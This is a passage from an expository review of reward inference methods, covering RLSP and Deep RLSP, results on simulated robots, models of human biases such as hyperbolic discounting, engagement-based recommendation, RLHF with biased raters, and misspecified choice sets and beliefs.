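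RLSP succeeds in both versions, but one of its weights is wrong. From the missing battery and the running train, it infers that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries. In this world the two preferences lead to nearly the same behaviour, so RLSP can hardly tell them apart from the observed state. The inferred dislike of batteries is harmless here because the robot needs to use one anyway, but in a house where batteries had other uses, it would reward the robot for getting rid of them. Averaging instead gives batteries a positive weight, because one remains in the observed state, and wrongly infers that the robot should not use it up.

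**Apples.** The specified reward is zero everywhere, and the true reward is 1 for each apple in a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. Neither penalty makes the robot pick apples, since both can only discourage change. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. It also infers a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying apples, neither of which is part of the true reward. Averaging also gives apples in the basket a positive weight, but it rewards the robot for staying at its original location, so the robot avoids the farthest of the three trees.

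**Far-away vase.** Here the vase is on the robot's route but far from Alice's. Alice would rarely have broken it whatever she wanted, so RLSP gives it a weight close to zero and the robot walks over it. Shah and colleagues count this as a limitation of RLSP. Lindner and colleagues say a method should learn nothing significant here, because an intact vase there is little evidence about Alice's wishes. They are right about the inference, but the robot still breaks the vase. The two penalties protect it because they don't depend on evidence that Alice cares, which is also why they block the batteries and the apple harvest.

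### Errors from assumptions about the past

In the first test, RLSP also infers a small positive reward for carpets, although the true reward gives them no weight. Most paths from Alice's known starting point to her door cross a carpet, so she crosses one in nearly all of the few histories that fit the observed state.

When Shah and colleagues gave every starting state the same probability instead, the carpet weight became slightly negative and close to zero. The weight on broken vases also shrank, because Alice had no chance to break one in many of the added histories. But knowing less about Alice improved the robot's behaviour, because it no longer broke the far-away vase. Alice had not started at the purple door, but if she had, her shortest path would have led over that vase, so the robot treated the intact vase as evidence that she had avoided it.

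The assumed number of steps, T, matters more. If T is too low, almost any reward could explain what Alice did in that time, and RLSP performs worse. If T is too high, RLSP still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful. But it underestimates her interest in tasks, since she apparently had plenty of time and did little.

The apples show how large this error can be. Suppose that fetching an apple takes ten steps, and that every ten steps Alice makes a noisy choice between fetching one and doing something equally long that she is indifferent to. If she has been there for 30 steps, two apples in the basket mean that she fetched one on two occasions out of three. The logarithm of the odds is then 0.7, so an apple is worth 0.7 more to her than the effort of fetching it. If the robot assumes 100 steps, she fetched one on only two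 occasions out of ten, and the same basket implies that an apple is worth 1.4 less than the effort. (These numbers are invented; in the published test, a long horizon lowered the robot's true reward.)

The battery test went wrong for a different reason. The train runs for only ten steps per battery, so it can't have been running for 100 steps on one battery. Alice must have done nothing about the train until the 98th step, and hardly any reward function explains that behaviour.

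Shah and colleagues describe the loss of performance as graceful, because a robot with the wrong T did about as well as one that followed only the specified reward. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls RLSP "highly sensitive" to T. The wrong T did little damage, but it could remove most of the benefit of using RLSP, so both descriptions fit the results.

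Chandra and colleagues avoid the problem by considering histories of every length. They also allow for the person being observed partway through a journey, and assume the observation was equally likely to come at any point along the path. Their algorithm builds possible pasts backwards from the observed state, as computer graphics programs trace light backwards from a camera, and stops at random. It corrects the weights of longer histories so that the random stopping doesn't bias the estimate. In a 7 by 7 grid, ten samples per goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000.

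The inferences also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who looked at the same scenes. This suggests that the algorithm models how people interpret a scene, but people can be wrong about what someone wants. The algorithm also assumes that the person is heading for one goal from a known list. It can infer which gem someone is walking towards, but it doesn't estimate how much they would mind breaking a vase on the way.

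### When the inferred and specified rewards conflict

The state of a room reflects what Alice managed to do as well as what she wanted. If her room is messy because she has been busy, RLSP will not infer that she likes it clean, and an instruction to clean it will conflict with the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues also point to preferences that were satisfied without human action. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so a method that looks for the effects of their actions will not find this preference.

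The specified reward and the inferred reward often conflict even when the inference is good, because people usually ask a robot to change something and the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are. Instead of adding the two rewards, Shah and colleagues also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior. The results were very similar, with some evidence that adding was slightly more robust.

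Adding the rewards inferred from two sources hides the disagreement between them, though. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually chose cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The flights on offer cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Adding the weights gives −10 for each dollar and each hour, so the assistant books the five-hour flight. That flight isn't the best under either original set of weights, and nothing in the summed weights shows that the assistant should have asked Alice.

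Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want a range of plausible rewards instead of a single sum. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates someone who follows each of the two rewards part of the time, then uses IRL to find one reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions produces the range. They prove that a noisily rational robot following any reward in the range earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original ones, though this doesn't help if both are bad.

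They also tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where RLSP supplied one of the two rewards. The kitchen already contained a cake, so RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and nearly zero on everything else. The specified reward also favoured cakes, and the robot correctly made another one. Six of the seven combination methods passed, including simple addition, so the test shows little about how to handle a real conflict between rewards.

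### Simulating backwards with neural networks

RLSP can't list the states of a robot whose joints can be at any angle. Deep RLSP, the extension by Lindner and colleagues, instead samples a limited number of histories, starting at the observed state and working backwards. Simulating forwards from random starting points would waste nearly all of the samples, because few would end in the observed state.

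This requires two neural networks. The inverse policy takes a state and predicts which action the person took just before it. The inverse dynamics model takes that action and the state it led to, and predicts the state before the action. Applying the two in turn produces a possible past, one step at a time. One update of the weights then takes three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ for T steps and add up the features along the way.
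2. From the state where the backward simulation ended, simulate forwards for T steps with the policy that suits the current weights, and add up the features again.
3. Change the weights in the direction of the backward total minus the forward total.

If the current weights reward broken vases but the vase in s₀ is intact, the vase is intact in the backward simulation but gets broken in the forward one, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases. The weights stop changing once the two simulations' feature totals agree. The forward simulation supplies the prediction that feature averaging leaves out.

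Lindner and colleagues take the average of 200 simulations backward in time and 200 forward. They leave out RLSP's correction for luck, which is zero on average and takes a lot of computation. After each update to the inferred reward, they retrain the policy and the inverse policy, because the best guess about what the person did depends on what they wanted.

Deep RLSP learns only the weights on its features. Lindner and colleagues train the features beforehand, normally on runs of a random policy, because a network that learned features from a single observed state could explain the evidence by rewarding only that state.

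Small errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulate as the simulation moves further into the past. Lindner and colleagues start with T = 1 and gradually lengthen the histories to 10 steps, which they found crucial to good performance. Results were worse when they continued to 30 steps. T no longer has to match the time the person actually spent, because they train the inverse models on many kinds of runs, not only on runs of length T from her likely starting states.

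The drawback is that Deep RLSP can't use information about where the person started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice leaving San Francisco airport. If she began her day in Tokyo, she must have taken a different flight than if she began it in New York. In principle, Deep RLSP could even infer that nothing happened in the past and that the person wants to do nothing, though this didn't occur in their experiments.

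On the five gridworlds, Deep RLSP behaved the same way as the original algorithm. Lindner and colleagues used the hand-written features for these tests because nothing would lead a network to single out the location of a purple door. Shah, Abbeel and Dragan co-wrote both papers, so this agreement is not an independent replication.

### Results on simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues then used a physics simulator with three robots: a pendulum that has to stay upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. Each method received these states as examples of the task. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an existing imitation method, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. The pendulum falls very quickly under random actions, so Lindner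 and colleagues also trained its features and inverse dynamics model on runs of an expert policy that balances it.

The scores for Deep RLSP and averaging are the true reward earned by a new policy trained on the inferred reward. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard errors in brackets. The number after each task is the score of the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | States | Deep RLSP | Averaging | GAIL |
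|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000) | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Pendulum | 10 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| Pendulum | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 10 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −296 (172) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −54 (295) |
| Cheetah, backwards (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
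| Cheetah, backwards | 10 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −283 (45) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall (3,274) | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 10 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 813 (200) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 501 (227) |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |
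| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 784 (229) |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 508 (259) |

With one observed state, Deep RLSP's mean score on the pendulum was 303, with a standard error of 299, against 6 for averaging. Scores can't be negative, so a standard error that close to the mean of three runs is possible only if one run earned nearly all the reward. The figures fit one run of about 900 and two of about 4. Deep RLSP therefore seems to have kept the pendulum up in one run out of three, and the results for 10 and 50 states follow the same pattern. When Lindner and colleagues added a rule that favoured histories with a likely starting state, the mean scores became 6, 667 and 5, which also look like the result of individual runs either succeeding or failing.

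Averaging has the higher score in nine of the fifteen rows. Most of these gaps are small compared with the standard errors, and the only task with a clear winner is running backwards. On that task, reconstructing the past made the inferred reward worse. With one state, averaging scored more than twice as much as Deep RLSP, and it stayed well ahead with 10 and 50 states.

The result surprised Lindner and colleagues, who attributed it to how well a single state specifies running. The state includes each joint's speed as well as its position, so a snapshot of a cheetah running backwards shows most of what the robot has to do, even without any history.

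Lindner and colleagues don't explain why averaging failed on the pendulum. One possible reason is that an upright pendulum is halfway between falling left and falling right. A reward that is a weighted sum of features can easily favour an extreme, such as the greatest backward speed, but it can favour a midpoint only if some feature is highest there. If no learned feature was highest when the pendulum was upright, Deep RLSP would have had the same difficulty, which would fit its failure in two of three runs. They did not test this explanation.

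The hopper results depend heavily on the scoring. Policies from Deep RLSP hopped but often fell over, which ended the run early, while GAIL's stood still or fell slowly and so collected reward for longer. When a fall reduced the reward but didn't end the run, both Deep RLSP and averaging scored higher than GAIL. Waypoints, the variant that rewards the robot for being near any observed state, scored below zero on both running tasks.

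A further test used two skills for which no true reward exists, a cheetah balancing on its front leg and one making big forward leaps. Reconstructing the past seemed to help here. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. Its leaps were poor when it learned from one state but quite close to the original with 50. Averaging and Waypoints produced nothing that resembled either skill. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, after an attempt to measure the similarity automatically was inconclusive. The good behaviour also came from the policies that Deep RLSP trained while learning the rewards, and it got worse when the researchers optimised those rewards more strongly.

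## Treating a person's systematic mistakes as random noise

RLSP and the maximum entropy methods all assume that the person is noisily rational. Such a person may often make mistakes, but for any positive β she won't pick the worse of two options more often than the better one.

People sometimes choose the worse of two options more often than the better one. Suppose someone does this 75% of the time, always for the same reason. The log odds of her choosing the better option are ln(1/3), or about −1.1. If β is the model's assumption about how reliably she chooses what she values more, the maximum likelihood estimate of how much more she values the better option is −1.1/β. Changing β makes the inferred preference stronger or weaker, but no positive β reverses it, and more observations only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

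Hyperbolic discounting can produce mistakes of this kind. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later, while the standard exponential discount is γᵗ. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone with k = 1 and time in days. She takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's payment is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. On the 30th day she changes her mind and takes the $100. An exponential discounter never changes her mind like this, because a delay of 30 days multiplies the value of both payments by the same number.

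Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, apply the same discounting to a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, have a reward of 30. Before she joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her. After she joins, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive discounter doesn't foresee this, so she joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated discounter foresees it and never joins.

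Suppose the naive person does this repeatedly, and we fit a noisily rational model with exponential discounting, in which going home has a reward of 0. She usually goes home once she is a member, so under this model exercise and its benefits must together be worth less than 0. Joining then brings her nothing except the fee, yet she usually joins, so the fee must have a positive value. We would conclude that she enjoys paying for gym memberships and doesn't find exercise worth the effort. In fact the fee is a cost, and without discounting the whole plan would gain her 13.

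### A diner who passes a donut store

Evans and colleagues studied how to avoid such conclusions in a small gridworld with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each place gives the diner some utility on arrival and some one step later, so a meal can be tempting at first but worth less overall than another.

One diner sets out for the cafe by the shortest route but stops at a donut store on the way. A simple preference for either place doesn't explain this, because she would have gone to the store's other branch, which is closer to where she started, if she preferred donuts, and would have kept walking if she preferred the cafe. But a naive hyperbolic discounter who prefers the cafe could easily take this route, because the donuts become more attractive than the cafe only when she is close to them. A sophisticated diner with similar preferences takes a longer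 route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

Evans and colleagues keep the noisy choice rule but change the values that enter it. They divide utility that arrives after a delay d by 1 + kd. To value a first step, the diner also has to predict her later choices. The naive diner assumes she will weigh the options later as she does now, while the sophisticated diner correctly predicts that whatever is close by then will look better to her than it does now.

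They then infer everything about the diner at once:

P(diner | actions) ∝ P(actions | diner) × P(diner)

Here "diner" stands for her utilities, her beliefs about which places are open, her discount rate k, the noise in her choices, and whether she discounts naively, sophisticatedly or not at all. Evans and colleagues give every value within fixed limits the same prior probability and calculate the result for a grid of combinations. Two explanations remain for the diner who stops for donuts. Either her choices are very noisy, or she discounts naively and values the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

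The approach matters most when a person's habits hide her preference. In one test, a diner eats donuts on two of three occasions and takes the long way round to the cafe on the third. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if it starts by assuming that very noisy choices are less likely. Since 0.59 is close to even odds, the joint model's main benefit here is that it doesn't treat the two-to-one count as decisive.

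False beliefs can also explain the diner's route. If the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she might have taken the long route to the cafe because she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and carried on. The joint model includes this possibility as well as the possibility that she was avoiding temptation. It also links what she believed about the shop to how much she likes noodles, so a strong liking is likely only if she thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is not evidence of how much she likes noodles.

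Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three dinners, 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and a 95% margin for a sample of 50 would normally be about 14 points. Another experiment gave stronger support, as people who had seen two earlier dinners that suggested a liking for the cafe rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut stop. But people and the model could agree and both be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for future work.

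Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar failure with procrastination. Someone has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. A consistent planner would write it on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, a noisily rational model gives a very high probability that the paper matters less to her than the effort of writing it. When she writes it, the estimate returns almost to its starting point, because only a high level of noise can explain the whole sequence. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

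Accurate predictions might not reveal that a model has a person's preferences wrong. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100, a model in which she simply enjoys boring work correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days.

Even with the right model of how a person discounts, unlimited observation of their behaviour may not settle which reward function is right. If the person is noisily rational and discounts exponentially, the reward functions that fit their behaviour differ only in harmless ways. Skalse and Abate prove that hyperbolic discounting usually leaves harmful differences. In nearly every environment that always ends after a limited number of steps, another reward function would produce the same behaviour in the person but have a different best policy for a robot that discounts exponentially, unless the robot discounts the first step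 by the same factor as the person.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Hyperbolic discounting is only one bias, and psychologists have described many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight kinds of irrationality by writing each one as a change to the same formula, the Bellman update:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the most reward a person can expect from state s onwards. To calculate it, the update adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state s′, averages over the possible next states, and keeps the highest result. A planner can start with every value at zero and repeat the update until the values stop changing. Each round extends the values to include rewards one step further away. The rational person then picks an action that gives the highest result.

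Each part of the formula can go wrong in its own way.

| Part of the update | Bias | How the biased person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random noise | She picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities of the next states | Illusion of control | She treats the likeliest result as more certain than it is |
| Probabilities of the next states | Optimism or pessimism | She overestimates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
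| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses can count for more than gains |
| Sum of reward and later value | Extremal | She cares about the best moment rather than the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Later rewards count for too little |
| Discounting | Short horizon | She stops after h rounds, so she ignores anything more than h steps away |
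| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Her discounting is steep for the near future and shallow for the far future |

Each bias has a number that controls its strength. For optimism, this number is ω. The person multiplies the probability of each result by exp(ω × its value), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. She is rational when ω = 0 and pessimistic when ω is negative.

Chan and colleagues simulated the people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and because real people have several biases at once. Their main test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state led to one of two possible next states. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The robot observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated the probability of every reward function exactly by Bayes' rule,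 which avoided approximation error.

The score is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the robot assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. The robot's prior, its belief before observing anything, treats all 64 rewards as equally likely and scores ln 64, or about 4.2. Assigning the true reward a probability of 90% scores 0.1, and assigning it one chance in a thousand scores 6.9. A robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward can therefore score worse than its prior.

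### What the simulations found

When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational with β = 10, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The log loss also depended much more on whether the robot used the right model than on which bias the person had.

In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks on slippery ice with holes and two rewards. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she plans only for the nearer reward and walks towards it even if the other is much larger. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearer reward were worth nearly as much as the farther one. The robot therefore infers that the two rewards are similar, although her route contains no information about the reward she ignored.

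More surprisingly, robots with a correct model of the person's bias could infer the true reward more easily from some biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias. With 30 observed steps, strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a version of the illusion of control and by random noise with β = 10. But these comparisons used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

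Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In the same icy world, suppose the larger reward is worth 4. A rational person walks round the hole to reach it whether the smaller reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0, so a robot that knows how far ahead she looks can tell which value is right.

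Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver who wants to merge into another lane and keep up her speed. She could have any of four weights on speed, so the robot's log loss before it saw her drive was ln 4, or 1.386. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way under all four weights, and the log loss was 1.383. When she planned only three steps ahead, she overtook by going off the road if she cared a lot about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690. The shorter plan made her preferences easier to infer, but she drove worse. These results assume that the robot knows exactly how far ahead she plans.

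When the robot had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still often did better than when it assumed random noise. It also did better when it correctly assumed the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula, such as a low discount factor for someone who looked only a few steps ahead. But it needed a precise model to learn more from biased behaviour than it would from rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues also told the robot which bias to expect in all these tests, whereas a robot in someone's home would have to learn it.

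### Inferring what users want from engagement

Social media companies face this problem with millions of people. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Systems like this assume that people engage with what they want to see, which is similar to the assumption behind IRL, though they don't use IRL itself.

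Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the company to the host of a party whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. In their model, a user watches one item after another, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants to continue. While she does, each item is worth v to her on average. Each item also costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. But with probability p an item triggers an impulse that carries her on to the next one, even after she has stopped getting anything out of it. Her expected session length and net benefit are

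length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away. The table shows the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Probability of an impulse to continue, p | Average items watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A company that tried out these values of p would see engagement nearly triple while almost all of the benefit disappeared, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content with the highest engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Yet a session of 29 items can also be good for the user. If p were 0 and the content held her interest for that long, the benefit would be 58. Even a company that wants only to make its users happy can't distinguish the two cases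 by session length alone.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the assumption on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked whether the user wanted to see posts like each one.

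Users rated the posts chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially in politics. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and the audit covered a single period.

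People's stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 posts by users' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Survey answers can also reflect what sounds respectable. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, tried to reduce this problem by asking participants to design a feed for an invented person based on that person's stated values.

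Temporary behaviour can also have lasting effects on a ranking. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and their engagement stayed different after it ended. The recommender may have treated a reaction to the campaign as a lasting preference, or the campaign may have uncovered interests that users already had. Engagement data alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

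Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check when engagement is a reliable guide. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if impulses are rare and all the content has roughly the same value.

### Biased ratings of language models

Language model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method applies the noisy rule with one fixed β to every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on questions where people tend to make known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

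The simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training and 1.8% after training with β = 1. Other fixed values of β gave about the same result. We would expect this from the calculation of −1.1/β, because changing β rescales the reward without correcting its sign.

Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β. A second language model estimated the probability that the rater's choice reflected a bias, and the higher this was, the less the choice counted. This raised the share of correct answers to 67.6%. But the raters were simulated, and the method depended on recognising the bias. For the four biases that the second model identified little better than chance, the gain was at most one percentage point. The researchers also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule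 people's choices could be paternalistic. Many questions about preferences, unlike the ones they used, have no correct answer.

### When random noise is a good enough model

Despite these failures, the noisily rational model is a good place to start because it is much easier to compute. If a joint model has six unknown quantities and we try ten values of each, we have to work out how a person would plan under each of a million combinations. The noisily rational model has fewer unknowns, and for simple choices an uphill search reliably finds the best weights.

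It also tolerates errors in the assumed amount of noise. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. In practice, β can still matter, especially with few observations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four values of β in gridworlds and found it safer to slightly underestimate a person's rationality than to overestimate it. This is probably because a high β makes every slip count as strong evidence of a preference.

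The noise is also informative, as the owner's slips in the hall were. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone still learning to act well. If we assume only that her average loss shrinks towards zero, her behaviour may reveal almost nothing about how she ranks the options she rejects. If the person is instead noisily rational, the paper derives guarantees on the error in the inferred reward. It also notes that a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which doesn't fit people's limited ability to plan.

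Some human error is close to random. Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi routes better with a noisy model than by assuming that drivers take the fastest road, and Evans and colleagues kept random noise in their model of the diner. The baseline can also tolerate a small bias when preferences are strong. If a habit lowers the log odds of choosing the better option by 0.5, a preference that would have produced log odds of 2 looks weaker, at 1.5, but one that would have produced 0.3 looks reversed, at −0.2. A robot that relies on the baseline is therefore most likely to mistake something a person dislikes for something they like when their preference is weak or the bias is strong.

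## Mistaken assumptions about a person's options, beliefs and concerns

A robot can also misread someone who chooses well if it is wrong about which options she had. Suppose the way round the hall has a door in it, and somebody sometimes locks the door without the robot noticing. When the door is open, the owner behaves as before, going round on 73% of days with a 2-minute detour and 27% of days with a 6-minute one. When it is locked, she has to cross the carpet. If the door is locked on half of all days, the robot sees her go round on 36.5% of days with the shorter detour and 13.5% of days with the longer one. Solving the same two equations now gives −0.33 per minute and −0.10 per crossing, instead of −0.5 and −2, so a crossing seems to bother her as much as 18 seconds of walking instead of four minutes. If the door is locked on 60% of days, the weight on crossings is +0.27, and the robot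 infers that she likes walking on the carpet.

### Options the person did not have

A person's choice set is the set of options she is actually choosing from. An option may be missing from it because a door is locked or because she overlooks it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. A shopper buys the more expensive pack because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and she never notices the other. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

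Freedman and colleagues sort these mistakes into classes, each named with a letter and a number. The letter depends on the best option among all those the person had or the robot assumed she had. It is A if she could have chosen that option and B if she couldn't. The number describes how the robot's assumed set of options differs from hers.

| Class | Could she choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
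|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a set containing only options she had can't contain a best option that she lacked. The classes also exclude any case where she picks something the robot thought impossible, because the robot would then know that its assumption was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

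The figures come from four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person picked the best path from a random set. The robot then inferred her weights on lava and time, once assuming her real choice set and once assuming a wrong one. Regret here means the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the real one, so it can be negative.

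The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did no damage. The high mean in class B3 comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst of which was 24.7.

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because the person picks the same path from either set. If a robot loses 0.04 by assuming the smaller set when the larger one is real, it gains 0.04 by assuming the larger set when the smaller one is real. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero whenever the person would make the same choice from both sets and either set is equally likely to be the real one while the robot assumes the other. This is reassuring only if the robot errs equally often in both directions, and a robot that never notices locked doors always errs in the same one.

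Class B3 is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. Suppose the cyclist who dislikes busy roads knows only two routes, one with three busy roads and one with four, and takes the one with three. If the robot assumes she chose among routes with one, two and three busy roads, she appears to have picked the busiest. A stronger liking for busy roads always explains that choice better, so the maximum likelihood weight on busy roads grows without limit.

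If the robot's assumed set also contained the four-road route, the mistake would belong to class B2 and the estimate would stop at +0.42. The sign would still be wrong, but the robot would count the route she turned down as evidence against her loving traffic.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This protects the robot only if the person had at least two options and so turned something down. The owner behind the locked door had only one, and the robot's mistake came entirely from assuming there were more. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to treat a goal as the place to stop. The robot assumed she had also considered one other path, which avoided the lava altogether. This gave it a badly wrong picture of her preferences and a regret of 0.666.

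The same analysis applies to RLSP. When a robot learns from the state of a room, the choice set is every state the person could have reached in T steps, so a robot that assumes the wrong T also assumes the wrong choice set.

### False beliefs about what actions do

A person may know all her options but be wrong about what they lead to. Suppose two switches on Alice's wall control a heater and a fan, and she has mixed them up. She values warmth 2 more than a breeze, so under the noisy rule with β = 1 she presses what she believes is the heater switch 88% of the time, and the fan turns on. A robot that knows the wiring, and assumes she does too, infers that she prefers the fan by 2, which is the right size of preference but in the wrong direction.

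The error comes from Q(s, a), the value of an action, which depends on what happens after it. Standard IRL calculates Q using the real effects of each action, whereas *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the effects the person expects. The robot first infers the person's beliefs about those effects from tasks whose rewards are known. For example, if it knows that Alice wants heat and sees her press the fan switch, it can infer what she believes about the switches. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers her rewards in new tasks.

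Observing Alice on one known task is not enough to infer what she thinks each switch does. If she only ever tries to get warm, the robot could explain everything she does by supposing that she thinks every switch turns on the heater. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also test restricting the robot to beliefs in which each action has an effect that some action in that situation really can have. This allows for Alice mixing up the switches, but not for her believing that a switch makes tea when none does.

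In a simulated gridworld, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of a person with false beliefs. It learned the rewards accurately when it was given her beliefs, inferred in a separate first stage. A variant that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

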